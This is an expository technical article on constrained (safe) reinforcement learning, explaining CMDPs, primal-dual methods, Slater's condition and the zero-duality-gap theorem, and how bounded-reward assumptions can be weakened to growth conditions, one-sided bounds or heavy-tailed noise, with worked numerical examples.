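# Bounded rewards and strictly feasible policies in safe reinforcement learning: when the assumptions hold and what happens when they fail

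## Constrained reinforcement learning and its two standard assumptions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some expected cost, such as the number of collisions, at or below a fixed limit. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) lists driving, robotics, healthcare and large language models among the areas where such limits matter. Most proofs that a safe learning algorithm converges, or that its result respects the limits, start from two assumptions: that rewards and costs are bounded, and that at least one way of acting keeps every expected cost strictly below its limit.

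### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual model of the agent's task is a Markov decision process. At each time step t the environment is in a state sₜ and the agent takes an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is the agent's rule for acting: it assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. Every step yields a reward r(s,a). A reward that arrives t steps from now carries the weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so distant rewards count for less. The expected return of a policy is

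R(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ].

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s,a) to each step. The expected cost C(π) is the same discounted sum with c in place of r, and the threshold d is the largest expected cost the constraint allows. The problem is then to

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

With several constraints, each has a cost Cᵢ and a threshold dᵢ. A policy that meets all the constraints is feasible. Many papers instead require a utility to be at least some threshold, and changing the signs converts one form into the other.

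Suppose a hospital delivery robot earns reward for parcels delivered, each collision costs 1, and the hospital tolerates 0.6 expected collisions per shift. For simplicity, the robot's only decision is which route to use for the shift. The lobby route has an expected return of 10 and 1.0 expected collisions, and the service corridor has an expected return of 6 and 0.2 expected collisions. The lobby exceeds the limit, while the corridor leaves most of it unused. The best policy chooses between them with a fair coin flip at the start of each shift, which gives an expected return of 8 and exactly 0.6 expected collisions. As Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, the optimal policy of a CMDP is in general stochastic, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy without randomness.

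### Non-convex in the policy, linear in the occupancy measure

The robot makes only one decision. When an agent makes several in sequence, the probability of a path is a product of action probabilities, which makes the problem non-convex. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with two junctions. The agent goes right at the first with probability p (otherwise the episode ends) and up at the second with probability q. Going right and then up earns a reward of 1, so the expected return is pq. The policies p = q = 3/4 and p = q = 1/4 have returns of 9/16 and 1/16, which average 5/16, but the policy halfway between them has a return of only 4/16.

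The set of feasible policies has the same defect. In cost form, the example assigns a cost of 1 to going right twice, so the expected cost is p(1 − q), and the threshold is 0.1. The policies p = q = 10/11 and p = q = 1/11 both cost about 0.083, so both are feasible. Averaging their action probabilities gives p = q = 1/2, which costs 0.25 and is therefore infeasible.

A change of variables removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair,

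μ(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

(Some authors multiply it by 1 − γ so that it sums to one.) The return is the sum of μ(s,a) r(s,a) over all pairs, and the cost is the sum of μ(s,a) c(s,a), so both are linear in μ. The conditions that make μ a genuine occupancy measure are linear too. No entry may be negative, and the discounted visits to each state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow arriving from other visits:

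Σₐ μ(s,a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) μ(s′,a′),

where ρ is the distribution of starting states, P holds the transition probabilities and the right-hand sum runs over all s′ and a′. With finitely many states and actions the whole CMDP becomes a linear program, a form that Ding and colleagues credit to Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook and that *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets out compactly. Dividing recovers the policy: π(a|s) is μ(s,a) divided by the total for state s. In states the agent never reaches, any action will do.

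In the two-junction example, averaging the occupancy measures of the two feasible policies and then dividing by the occupancy of each junction gives p = 1/2 and q = 101/121, or about 0.83. The cost of this mixed policy is still 0.083. The agent goes right half the time, but most of those right turns come from the policy that nearly always goes up afterwards, so the mixed policy also usually goes up after a right turn.

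### Multipliers and the primal-dual loop

A linear program needs a variable for every state-action pair, which is hopeless for a robot with a camera. Most algorithms therefore search over policies after all, and they handle the constraint by putting a price on it. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

L(π,λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d).

With λ fixed, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. The maximum over all policies is the dual function, D(λ). It is an upper bound on the constrained optimum, because every feasible policy has C(π) ≤ d and so the second term of L is never negative for it. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises this bound. The duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the constrained optimum, and strong duality holds when the gap is zero.

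For the robot, the Lagrangian is 10 − 0.4λ in the lobby and 6 + 0.4λ in the corridor. The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 5, where both equal 8, so the dual value is 8. The coin-flipping policy also has a return of 8, so the duality gap is zero. Without randomisation, the best feasible policy is the corridor, with a return of 6. The dual value is still 8, so the gap is 2. Randomisation matters in the general theory for the same reason, since the occupancy measures of deterministic policies do not form a convex set. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) needed a separate argument to prove a zero gap without randomisation.

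A primal-dual method looks for the best policy and the best multiplier together, by repeating two steps:

1. Policy step: improve π for the combined reward r − λc.
2. Multiplier step: replace λ by λ + η (C(π) − d), or by zero if that is negative, where η is a step size.

The multiplier rises when the policy's cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is below it. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a refinement of this scheme, calls it the canonical first-order approach to CMDPs and notes that it underlies many safe reinforcement learning algorithms. One is PPO-Lag, which adds a multiplier to the widely used training method PPO. Versions differ in how fully they optimize the policy between multiplier updates. Dual descent optimizes it almost completely, while versions that use less computation take a single gradient step.

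### Bounded rewards and Slater's condition

Rewards and costs are bounded if there is a number B such that |r(s,a)| ≤ B and |cᵢ(s,a)| ≤ B for every state, action and constraint. Theoretical papers usually rescale both to lie between 0 and 1. Returns and expected costs then lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The proofs use the bound to keep infinite sums finite and to limit the size of each update.

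The other assumption, Slater's condition, requires a strictly feasible policy: some policy π̄ and some margin ξ > 0 with Cᵢ(π̄) ≤ dᵢ − ξ for every constraint i. The largest margin that any policy can achieve on all constraints at once is the slack,

ζ = maxπ minᵢ (dᵢ − Cᵢ(π)).

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, call the single-constraint version the "Slater constant" and use it to measure the size of the feasible region. Slater's condition holds exactly when ζ is positive. The robot's slack is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the hospital lowered the threshold to 0.2, the slack would be zero and only the corridor would remain feasible. At 0.1 the slack would be −0.1, and no policy would meet the budget. The main role of positive slack in the proofs is to bound the optimal multiplier.

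Researchers mostly treat both assumptions as routine. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) call theirs "customary" in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Ding and colleagues describe Slater's condition as mild in practice because designers usually know a strictly feasible policy in advance. Whether this is true in a given application depends on the choice of thresholds.

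### The zero-gap theorem

The best-known result built on the two assumptions is in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019). The paper proves that a discounted CMDP has zero duality gap if the reward and all the costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. The theorem covers continuous states and actions and allows any stochastic policy. The result was not obvious, because non-convex problems in general have a duality gap.

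Their proof studies how the optimum changes with the threshold. Let v(d) be the best return available when the threshold is d. A standard theorem of convex analysis (Fenchel–Moreau) gives a zero gap whenever Slater's condition holds and v is concave, meaning that its graph never sags below the straight line between two of its points. What remains is to show concavity, and here the occupancy measure does the work:

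1. Take two thresholds, d₁ and d₂, with optimal policies π₁ and π₂.
2. Write return and cost as integrals of r and c against the occupancy measures. Boundedness justifies this rewriting, since it allows the infinite sum over time and the expectation to change places.
3. Mix the two occupancy measures in proportions α and 1 − α. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so the mixture belongs to some policy.
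4. By linearity, that policy's return is the same mixture of v(d₁) and v(d₂), and its cost is at most the same mixture of d₁ and d₂.
5. The optimum at the mixed threshold is therefore at least the mixture of the two optima, which is concavity.

At any interior point of a concave curve, some straight line touches the curve and never passes below it. The slope of this line is the optimal multiplier. The robot's curve rises from a return of 6 at a threshold of 0.2 to 10 at a threshold of 1.0, then stays flat. Its slope at 0.6 is 5, the multiplier found above. Slater's condition ensures that the threshold is not at the left end of the curve, where the only such line may be vertical.

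When states and actions are finite, the proof of a zero duality gap is shorter. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) write the CMDP as a linear program in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* and apply linear-programming duality, which requires a feasible policy, but not necessarily a strictly feasible one. Yu, Baek and Lee obtained a zero gap from feasibility alone even for a class of long-run-average problems that cannot be written directly as linear programs. They used Slater's condition only to bound the multiplier.

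Real agents use neural networks, which cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues showed that if a network can match any policy to within an error ε in every state, the dual value stays within a constant times ε/(1 − γ) of the true optimum. The constant grows with the bound on rewards and the size of the multipliers. They conceded that most networks in use do not meet this condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Their 2019 strong duality theorem remains a standard tool. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) obtains strong duality for a risk-averse problem by checking the same two assumptions and applying that theorem.

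### Zero gap, convergence and a safe deployed policy

The theorem shows that the duality gap is zero, but not that an algorithm converges or that the deployed policy satisfies the constraint. These are three separate claims, and each can hold or fail under different conditions.

A zero duality gap means that the primal and dual optimal values are equal, but it does not provide a way to compute them. To prove convergence, Paternain and colleagues also had to assume that the policy step always comes within a fixed error of the best policy for the current combined reward. The dual value then reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on this error and the step size. They tested the method on a grid world with a short route over an unsafe bridge and a longer route over a safe one. When they solved the policy step exactly, the measured gap effectively vanished. When they took a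 single gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and only to a neighbourhood of zero.

Ding and colleagues objected that the policy step is a non-convex problem, so assuming a near-perfect solution leaves out the hard part. They removed the assumption for finite problems with exact gradients. After T iterations of their method, the average shortfall in return and the average constraint violation (the amount by which expected cost exceeds the threshold) are both at most a constant times 1/√T. These are averages over all T policies, and individual policies can differ considerably from the average. In the robot example, the best response while λ is below 5 is the lobby, which exceeds the threshold by 0.4, so λ rises. Once λ passes 5, the best response is the corridor, which is 0.4 below the threshold, so λ falls again. As a result, λ hovers around 5 and the policy keeps switching between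 the two. Lu and colleagues ran a standard primal-dual method on a similar two-action problem, and its policies also oscillated.

If the robot spends half its iterations on each route, its average violation is zero, but its positive violation, in which safe episodes do not cancel unsafe ones, averages 0.2. Studies of learning on a live system usually report one of these two measures along with regret, which is the total reward lost during learning compared with the best feasible policy.

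The last policy from training may be a poor one to deploy. A common theoretical answer is a mixture policy, which stores every policy from training and draws one at random. Lu and colleagues object to the memory this takes. Their more serious objection is that the guarantee holds only on average over the draw, so any single policy drawn may violate the constraint badly.

Knowing the optimal multipliers is also not enough to find a policy that satisfies the constraints. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe an agent that patrols three regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them (in cost form, at most two thirds of its time away from each) and otherwise as much time as possible in the third. Choosing evenly between the two moves available in each region is optimal. At the optimal multipliers, however, the combined reward is the same in every region, so every policy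 maximises it, including those that ignore one region. If both multipliers are below their optimal values, the agent spends half its time in the third region, which leaves too little time to spend a third in each of the other two. If one multiplier is above its optimal value and larger than the other, the agent stays in the corresponding region all the time. These failures occur even though rewards are bounded and strictly feasible policies exist. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose continuing to update the multipliers after deployment, with a policy that takes them as an input. The agent's behaviour then satisfies the constraints in the long-run average with probability one, although it never settles on a single policy.

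Newer methods aim for a final policy that is good by itself. Lu and colleagues add a bonus for randomness to the objective, so that each multiplier has exactly one best policy, and prove that the last policy comes within ε of both optimal and feasible after roughly 1/ε^3.5 gradient evaluations. Such a policy may still violate the constraint slightly. Vaswani and colleagues distinguish this relaxed goal from the strict goal of zero violation. They reach the strict goal by training against a slightly tighter threshold, which is possible only if some policy satisfies the original constraint with room to spare. Even zero violation means only that the constraint holds in expectation. The coin-flipping robot meets its budget of 0.6 exactly, but on half of its shifts it drives through the lobby, with 1.0 expected collisions.

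## What bounded rewards do in the proofs, and which weaker conditions suffice

The proofs use the bound B on rewards and costs for four separate purposes: to keep returns finite, to interchange sums and expectations, to limit how far one update can move the multiplier, and to guarantee that averages over sampled episodes are close to the true values. A weaker condition may serve only some of these purposes.

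### Finite returns

If rewards are bounded by B, every return is at most B/(1 − γ), which is 10 for B = 1 and γ = 0.9. Without a bound, the discounted sum may diverge. For example, with the same γ, a reward that starts at 1 and doubles at every step has a discounted value of 1.8ᵗ at step t, so the total is infinite. Two policies with infinite returns can't be ranked by return. If the expected cost is infinite too, the Lagrangian becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

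If rewards grow more slowly, the discounted return stays finite. For example, if the reward at step t equals t, the return is γ/(1 − γ)², which is 90 for γ = 0.9. Many queueing problems use the long-run average instead of a discounted sum, and the average of these same rewards over the first n steps is (n − 1)/2, which grows without limit. Whether the average is finite then depends on the policy. *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization* (2024) studies networks of queues with unlimited buffers and notes that the average cost can be finite only if the network is positive recurrent, meaning that it keeps returning to the same states within a finite expected time. The network is not positive recurrent under a policy that serves jobs more slowly than they arrive.

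### Exchanging the sum and the expectation

Paternain and colleagues used the dominated convergence theorem to write returns in terms of occupancy measures. The theorem lets the expectation and the infinite sum be exchanged if a single quantity with a finite expectation is at least as large as the absolute value of every partial sum. If rewards are bounded in absolute value by B, the constant B/(1 − γ) is such a quantity.

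When rewards are unbounded, a policy's expected return can differ from the sum of its expected rewards, as a gambler's doubling game shows. The gambler starts with 1 and stakes everything on a fair coin flip at each step until the first loss. Suppose the rewards grow fast enough to cancel the discount, so that the discounted reward of the flip at step t is 2ᵗ or −2ᵗ. Every flip has an expected reward of 0, so the expectations add up to 0. But the gambler eventually loses with probability one. If the loss comes at step t, the earlier wins total 2ᵗ − 1 and the loss is 2ᵗ, so the return is −1 whatever t is. A linear program over occupancy measures would assign this policy a value of 0, the same as not playing, although its true expected return is −1.

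This cannot happen when all rewards have the same sign, because sums of non-negative terms have the same total in any order, even if that total is infinite.

### Bounded multiplier updates

The multiplier step adds η (C(π) − d) to λ. Let G be the largest possible size of C(π) − d, which is at most B/(1 − γ) + |d| when costs are bounded. If λ* is the optimal multiplier and the policy step is exact, expanding the square gives

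(λₖ₊₁ − λ*)² ≤ (λₖ − λ*)² − 2η (D(λₖ) − D(λ*)) + η²G².

The middle term measures progress toward λ*, and the last term measures overshoot. While the dual value exceeds its optimum by more than ηG²/2, progress is larger than overshoot, so λ moves closer to λ*. The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues includes a term of the same form as ηG²/2.

In the delivery robot example, G is 0.4. With η = 1, λ starts at zero, rises in steps of 0.4 to 4.8, and then alternates between 4.8 and 5.2. The dual function equals 8.08 at both values, which exceeds the optimum of 8 by exactly ηG²/2.

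Because G is squared, a tenfold increase in G requires a step size a hundred times smaller and raises the theorem's limit on the number of iterations a hundredfold. If G grows only because the units changed, the limit stays the same, since the optimal multiplier shrinks in proportion. The limit rises when some policies have costs far from the threshold. If G is infinite, no step size has a guarantee, because one bad policy can move λ arbitrarily far.

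### Concentration of sample averages

A learning algorithm does not know C(π) and has to estimate it from episodes. The standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent samples lie in an interval of width b, their average misses the true mean by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²/b²). Setting this equal to a failure probability δ gives

n = b² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, a range of 1 requires about 740 samples and a range of 100 about 7.4 million. A range of 100 is ordinary, since an episode's discounted cost has that range when per-step costs lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99.

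The square of the range also appears in recent safe-learning proofs. The algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can start by running a safe policy of unknown cost until it has estimated that cost well enough to begin the main learning. With k constraints and T total episodes, this first phase lasts at most 1 + 8b² ln(4kT/δ)/m² episodes, where b is the largest possible cost of an episode and m is the margin by which the safe policy meets its thresholds. If b is ten times larger and m stays the same, this upper bound is about a hundred times larger.

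Without any bound, no number of samples is enough to guarantee a reliable estimate of the expected cost. Suppose an episode costs 1,000,000 with a probability of one in a million and otherwise nothing. The expected cost is 1, but in 740 episodes there is a 99.9% chance of seeing only zeros. With a threshold of 0.5, this unsafe policy would appear to be well below the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes a similar underestimate in systems that infer costs from people's comparisons of behaviour. The usual Bradley–Terry model produces a symmetric cost distribution. If the true distribution has a long upper tail, the inferred mean is too low and can fall below the threshold while the true mean lies above it.

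### Duality needs finite values, not a uniform bound

The zero-gap theorem compares exact returns and costs, so its proof involves no sampling or updates. The proof requires the expected discounted sums of |r| and of each |cᵢ| to be finite for every policy, and the best achievable return to be finite. If Slater's condition also holds, the rest of the proof still works even if individual rewards are unbounded.

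Dufour and Genadot (2019), in *A convex programming approach for discrete-time Markov decision processes*, extended this idea to undiscounted problems where rewards and constraint functions may take either sign. Instead of a uniform bound, they require the positive parts of these functions to have totals below some finite limit across the whole program, and the negative parts to have a finite total under each policy. If Slater's condition and standard continuity and compactness assumptions also hold, the constrained problem has the same value as a convex program. Without discounting, a policy may visit a state infinitely often, so its occupancy measure can be infinite there, and infinite measures cannot be subtracted as ordinary vectors can. Dufour and Genadot therefore describe each solution by two finite components, one for where the visits are infinite and the other for their density elsewhere.

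A bound that is sufficient for duality can still greatly increase the number of samples needed. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* replaces each reward r by t − (t − r)₊/q, where t is a target, q is a small positive number and (t − r)₊ is the shortfall below the target, or zero if there is none. The new reward is bounded whenever r is, which is enough for duality. But for rewards between 0 and 1, t = 1 and q = 0.05, the new reward runs from −19 to 1. Because this range is 20 times wider, the sample size given by Hoeffding's inequality is 400 times larger for the same accuracy.

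### Growth conditions

The most direct replacement for a uniform bound lets rewards grow with the state, provided that the state does not drift too fast towards expensive regions. Choose a weight function w(s) ≥ 1 and constants M and β such that, for every state and action,

|r(s,a)| ≤ M w(s),  E[w(s′) | s,a] ≤ β w(s),  γβ < 1,

where s′ is the next state. The costs must satisfy the same inequality as the reward. The expected weight after t steps is then at most βᵗ w(s₀), and summing the series gives

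|R(π)| ≤ M w(s₀) (1 + γβ + (γβ)² + …) = M w(s₀)/(1 − γβ).

With β = 1.05 and γ = 0.9, γβ is 0.945 and the return is at most about 18.2 M w(s₀). Bounded rewards are the special case w = 1 and β = 1, where the bound is 10 M. For this γ the condition fails once β reaches 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so it fails for the doubling reward, which has β = 2.

Whether the condition holds can depend on the choice of w. Consider a queue whose cost per step is the number s of waiting jobs, with at most one new job per step on average. With the weight s + 1, the weight of an empty queue can double in one step, so β = 2 and the condition fails. With the weight s + 20, it rises on average from 20 to at most 21, so β = 1.05 works. Starting from an empty queue, the bound on the expected total cost is then 20/0.055, or about 364. This bound is loose, since the true figure is at most 90, but it is finite and holds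 for every policy.

*On the expected total reward with unbounded returns for Markov decision processes* (2017) credits this weighted-norm approach to Wessels. Later work applied weight functions to constrained problems, mostly in continuous time. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) allows rewards and costs that are unbounded above and below, which makes it hard to prove that an optimal policy exists. The usual proof takes the limit of a sequence of successively better occupancy measures, but ordinary weak convergence preserves the averages only of bounded continuous functions. If rewards are unbounded, a vanishing share of the visits could move to ever more distant states with ever larger rewards, and the limit would not include their contribution. The paper therefore uses a stronger, weighted form of convergence. *Continuous-time Markov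 Decision Processes with Finite-horizon Expected Total Cost Criteria* (2014) similarly uses powers of the weight function to set up the dual program of a constrained problem.

A growth condition makes returns finite and allows the sum and expectation to be exchanged, which restores the basis for duality. It also bounds the exact multiplier update, because |C(π) − d| is at most M w(s₀)/(1 − γβ) + |d| for every policy that starts in s₀. The policy step, however, uses values for every state, and these still grow with w(s), so convergence proofs that assume uniformly bounded values do not carry over unchanged. Sampled estimates may also have infinite variance, because the condition limits the expected weight but not its spread. A similar condition on w² would make the variance finite.

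### One-sided bounds

Proofs often need to limit growth in only one direction. A queue's cost, for example, can be arbitrarily high but never below zero. *Note on discounted continuous-time Markov decision processes with a lower bounding function* (2016) uses a weight function to bound only the negative part of the costs, in both unconstrained and constrained problems, and leaves the positive part unrestricted. The simplest version of this condition requires costs to stay above some fixed number. For the objective, it requires rewards to stay below some fixed number.

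If rewards are bounded above and costs are bounded below, every discounted value is well defined, though a return may be minus infinity and an expected cost may be plus infinity. These infinite values cause no problems as long as some feasible policy has a finite return, because a policy with infinite expected cost is infeasible and one with a return of minus infinity is never optimal. The Lagrangian is also well defined, because both of its terms can diverge only to minus infinity. Adding a constant makes all costs non-negative, so we can swap the sum and the expectation.

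Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, built a learning algorithm that relies on strong duality. They minimise a cost, which is the same as maximising its negative. For countably many states, they obtain strong duality by assuming that all costs exceed a fixed constant. Each iteration updates the multipliers once and the policy once. The policy update multiplies the probability of each action a in state s by exp(−ηQ(s,a)), where η is the step size and Q(s,a) is the expected discounted penalised cost after taking a in s. With step sizes that shrink like 1/√m at iteration m, the averaged policy's shortfall in the objective and its excess over the thresholds both fall like log T/√T after T iterations. Earlier methods with comparable rates had to solve for the optimal policy after every multiplier update.

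The duality result here covers unbounded costs, but the convergence theorem needs more. It assumes Slater's condition and a constant G that bounds both the constraint gap and Q(s,a), above and below, over all states and actions. Because Q also grows with the multipliers λ, the algorithm keeps them in a bounded region. Chen, Dong and Wang note that G exists whenever costs are uniformly bounded or there are finitely many states and actions. Q has no such bound in a queue with unlimited length and a cost proportional to that length.

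In tests on a small inventory problem with several products and a budget, where the optimum could be computed, the method's measured convergence matched the theorem. On a larger scheduling problem with several customer classes and server pools, the method produced policies as good as or better than the leading heuristics.

For long-run average costs, unboundedness can even help. Huizhen Yu (2019), in *On Linear Programming for Constrained and Unconstrained Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, proved a zero duality gap for problems with non-negative costs, countably many actions and a possibly continuous state space, under three conditions:

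- Some combination of policy and starting distribution satisfies the constraints and has a finite average for the cost in the objective.
- At least one of the costs is strictly unbounded, meaning that it exceeds any given level outside some compact (roughly, closed and bounded) set of states and actions.
- Transitions into each bounded region have probabilities that a single finite measure dominates, except on a part of the state space where the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state and the costs never jump upwards in the limit.

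The second condition takes the place of a bound. If the average of the unbounded cost is at most 10, the system spends at most 1% of its time where that cost exceeds 1,000. Along a sequence of good policies, the system therefore cannot keep spending a fixed share of its time in states with ever higher costs, and the sequence has a limit that is itself a solution. Earlier work also required a growth condition on the expected cost at the next state. Yu showed that this condition is unnecessary if the dual program uses bounded functions of the state.

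The theorem requires feasibility but not Slater's condition. Without Slater's condition, optimal multipliers may not exist, and a sequence of multipliers can approach the dual optimum without converging. Yu showed that a constraint's multiplier stays bounded along such a sequence if some feasible combination strictly satisfies that constraint. The multipliers of the other constraints also stay bounded if some combination, feasible or not, strictly satisfies all of those constraints and keeps the remaining average costs finite.

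Two limits of Yu's theorem matter in applications. First, its optimal solution is a policy together with a starting distribution, both of which the designer may choose. When the starting state is fixed, a constrained average-cost problem may have no optimal policy that depends only on the current state, even with finitely many states and actions. Second, the theorem concerns exact linear programs, so it provides no learning algorithm or convergence rate. *Performance of NPG in Countable State-Space Average-Cost RL* (2024) analyses the natural policy gradient learning method for average costs that grow with queue length, but its problem has no constraints.

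One-sided bounds are thus enough for values to be well defined, for sum and expectation to be exchanged, and for duality to hold. They do not limit the size of a multiplier update or help with estimating from samples.

### Heavy-tailed rewards and costs

Sampling error depends on how often extreme values occur. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, but inequalities like Hoeffding's still hold for it, with the standard deviation replacing the range. They also hold for all sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails shrink at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. *Safety by Design* (2026) uses this property in a bandit problem, a decision problem in which actions do not affect future states. Its safety constraint applies to the cost that actually occurs, and the algorithm is given only a sub-Gaussian upper bound on the noise.

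Heavy-tailed quantities produce extreme values much more often than light-tailed ones. The usual assumption is that E|X|^(1+ε) ≤ u for some ε in (0, 1]. The variance is finite when ε = 1 but may be infinite when ε is smaller. Plain averages are then unreliable, so proofs use two other estimators instead.

The truncated mean counts samples above a cut-off as zero. For a cut-off τ, this changes the expected value by at most u/τ^ε, and the samples that remain are bounded by τ. Raising the cut-off as data accumulate balances the two errors. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) states the resulting guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

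4 u^(1/(1+ε)) (ln(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)).

For u = 1, an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.05, estimating the mean by truncation takes about 19,200 samples when ε = 1 and about 1.5 million when ε = 0.5. If costs are non-negative, truncation biases the estimate downward, so a safe algorithm must add the error bound to the estimate before comparing it with the threshold.

The median of means splits the samples into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. As *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) explains, the result can be far from the true mean only if at least half of the block averages are. With a variance of 1 and blocks of 1,600 samples, each block average is off by more than 0.05 with probability at most 1/4. The probability that at least half of K independent block averages are off by that much is at most exp(−K/8), so 24 blocks, or 38,400 samples,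 bring the failure probability below 0.05.

An ordinary average would do better here. Its guarantee from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, requires 8,000 samples. The robust estimators become worthwhile when the failure probability must be tiny, as in learning proofs that need thousands of estimates to be right at the same time. The table gives the number of samples each guarantee requires for an error of 0.05.

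| Estimator and assumption | Failure probability 0.05 | Failure probability one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, range 1 | 740 | 2,900 |
| Plain average, range 100 | 7.4 million | 29 million |
| Plain average, variance at most 1 | 8,000 | 400 million |
| Truncated mean, second moment at most 1 | 19,200 | 88,400 |
| Median of means, variance at most 1 | 38,400 | 178,000 |

Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, applied such estimators to Markov decision processes with finitely many states. They proved that learning heavy-tailed rewards is, in the long run, harder than learning the transition probabilities, although the transition probabilities are usually the main difficulty. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the current rates. When the losses have a finite moment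 of order α = 1 + ε, its algorithm's regret after T episodes grows like T^(1/α) + √T, up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary changes the losses over time. No algorithm can improve the dependence on T by more than logarithmic factors. For α = 2 the regret grows like √T, as it does with bounded rewards. For α = 1.5 it grows like T^(2/3), so a million episodes give a regret of order 10,000 instead of 1,000. If the loss distributions stay fixed, the regret grows only like log²T, or like log T when the transition probabilities are known.

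In *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) obtained the same dependence on the number of episodes for large state spaces in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Their method fits the rewards with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a single extreme reward has limited influence. They also proved a matching lower bound.

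Most of these methods need the moment bound in advance. *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) cites a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can match the rates for a known bound when ε and u are unknown. An extra condition can remove this limitation. For non-negative losses with finite variance, the method in *Quantile of Means* (2026) keeps its regret bound up to constant factors without requiring the variance as an input.

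These results relax the bound on noise more than the bound on expected rewards. Chen, Liu and colleagues use the same moment bound σ for all states and actions, so every expected loss is at most σ in absolute value. Huang and colleagues assume that the total expected reward of any trajectory lies in a fixed range, and *Quantile of Means* limits the expected total loss of every policy. A queue whose expected cost grows with its length meets none of these conditions. Where they hold, expected returns are finite, sums and expectations can be interchanged, and multiplier updates based on exact expected costs are bounded. The robust estimators then control the error from sampling.

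Multiplier updates based on sampled costs need separate treatment because one extreme episode can still move λ a long way. Clipping each update is one remedy. *From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps* (2026) proves that clipped gradient methods, including a primal-dual descent-ascent method, converge with high probability when the noise has only a finite moment of order between 1 and 2. The step sizes and clipping levels depend on the noise level, the number of iterations and other quantities that a user may not know. *Online Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2025) shows that ordinary projected gradient steps also converge under such noise, at least in expectation. Because the dual problem is convex, such results suit the multiplier step when λ stays in a bounded region. They do not establish convergence for the policy step, where the problem is not convex in the policy.

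None of these heavy-tailed results for Markov decision processes includes a cost constraint. The closest result that does is for bandits, in *Budget-Constrained Bandits over General Cost and Reward Distributions* (Cayci, Eryilmaz and Srikant, 2020). Each action has a random cost and a random reward, and play continues until the total cost exceeds a budget. Always taking the action with the highest ratio of expected reward to expected cost is nearly optimal. The algorithm estimates this ratio in separate groups of samples and takes the median. If the costs have a finite moment of order slightly above 2 and the rewards have finite variance, the regret grows logarithmically with the budget, as it does for bounded costs. The algorithm must know the variances and covariances in advance.

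The budget in this problem only determines when play stops, so there is no threshold for a policy's expected cost to exceed. An algorithm for a heavy-tailed CMDP needs a guarantee on constraint violation as well as on regret. One plausible approach is to combine a robust cost estimate with the tightened threshold that Vaswani and colleagues used for bounded problems. The tightening would have to cover the estimation error, so the slack would have to exceed that error. With u = 1 and ε = 0.5, the truncated-mean guarantee requires about 1.5 million episodes to reduce the error for a single policy to 0.05.

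## Whether rewards and costs are bounded in deployed systems

Whether rewards and costs are bounded depends on where they come from. A collision indicator can only be 0 or 1, while a cost based on queue length can keep growing as long as customers arrive. A designer can also cap any reward or cost. Most of the evidence on constrained learning comes from simulators and numerical experiments. The main exception is training language models on learned reward scores, which is in everyday use, though its standard form has no explicit cost constraint.

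### Signals with a natural bound

Collision indicators, success flags and sensors with a fixed range all have a known maximum. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) assume such maxima for both rewards and costs in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They tested their primal-dual method on simulated benchmarks, including HASARD, where the agent sees through a first-person camera and the cost budget is 5 or 50. In six of 18 HASARD settings, the method earned more reward than the human baseline and kept its mean cost within the budget.

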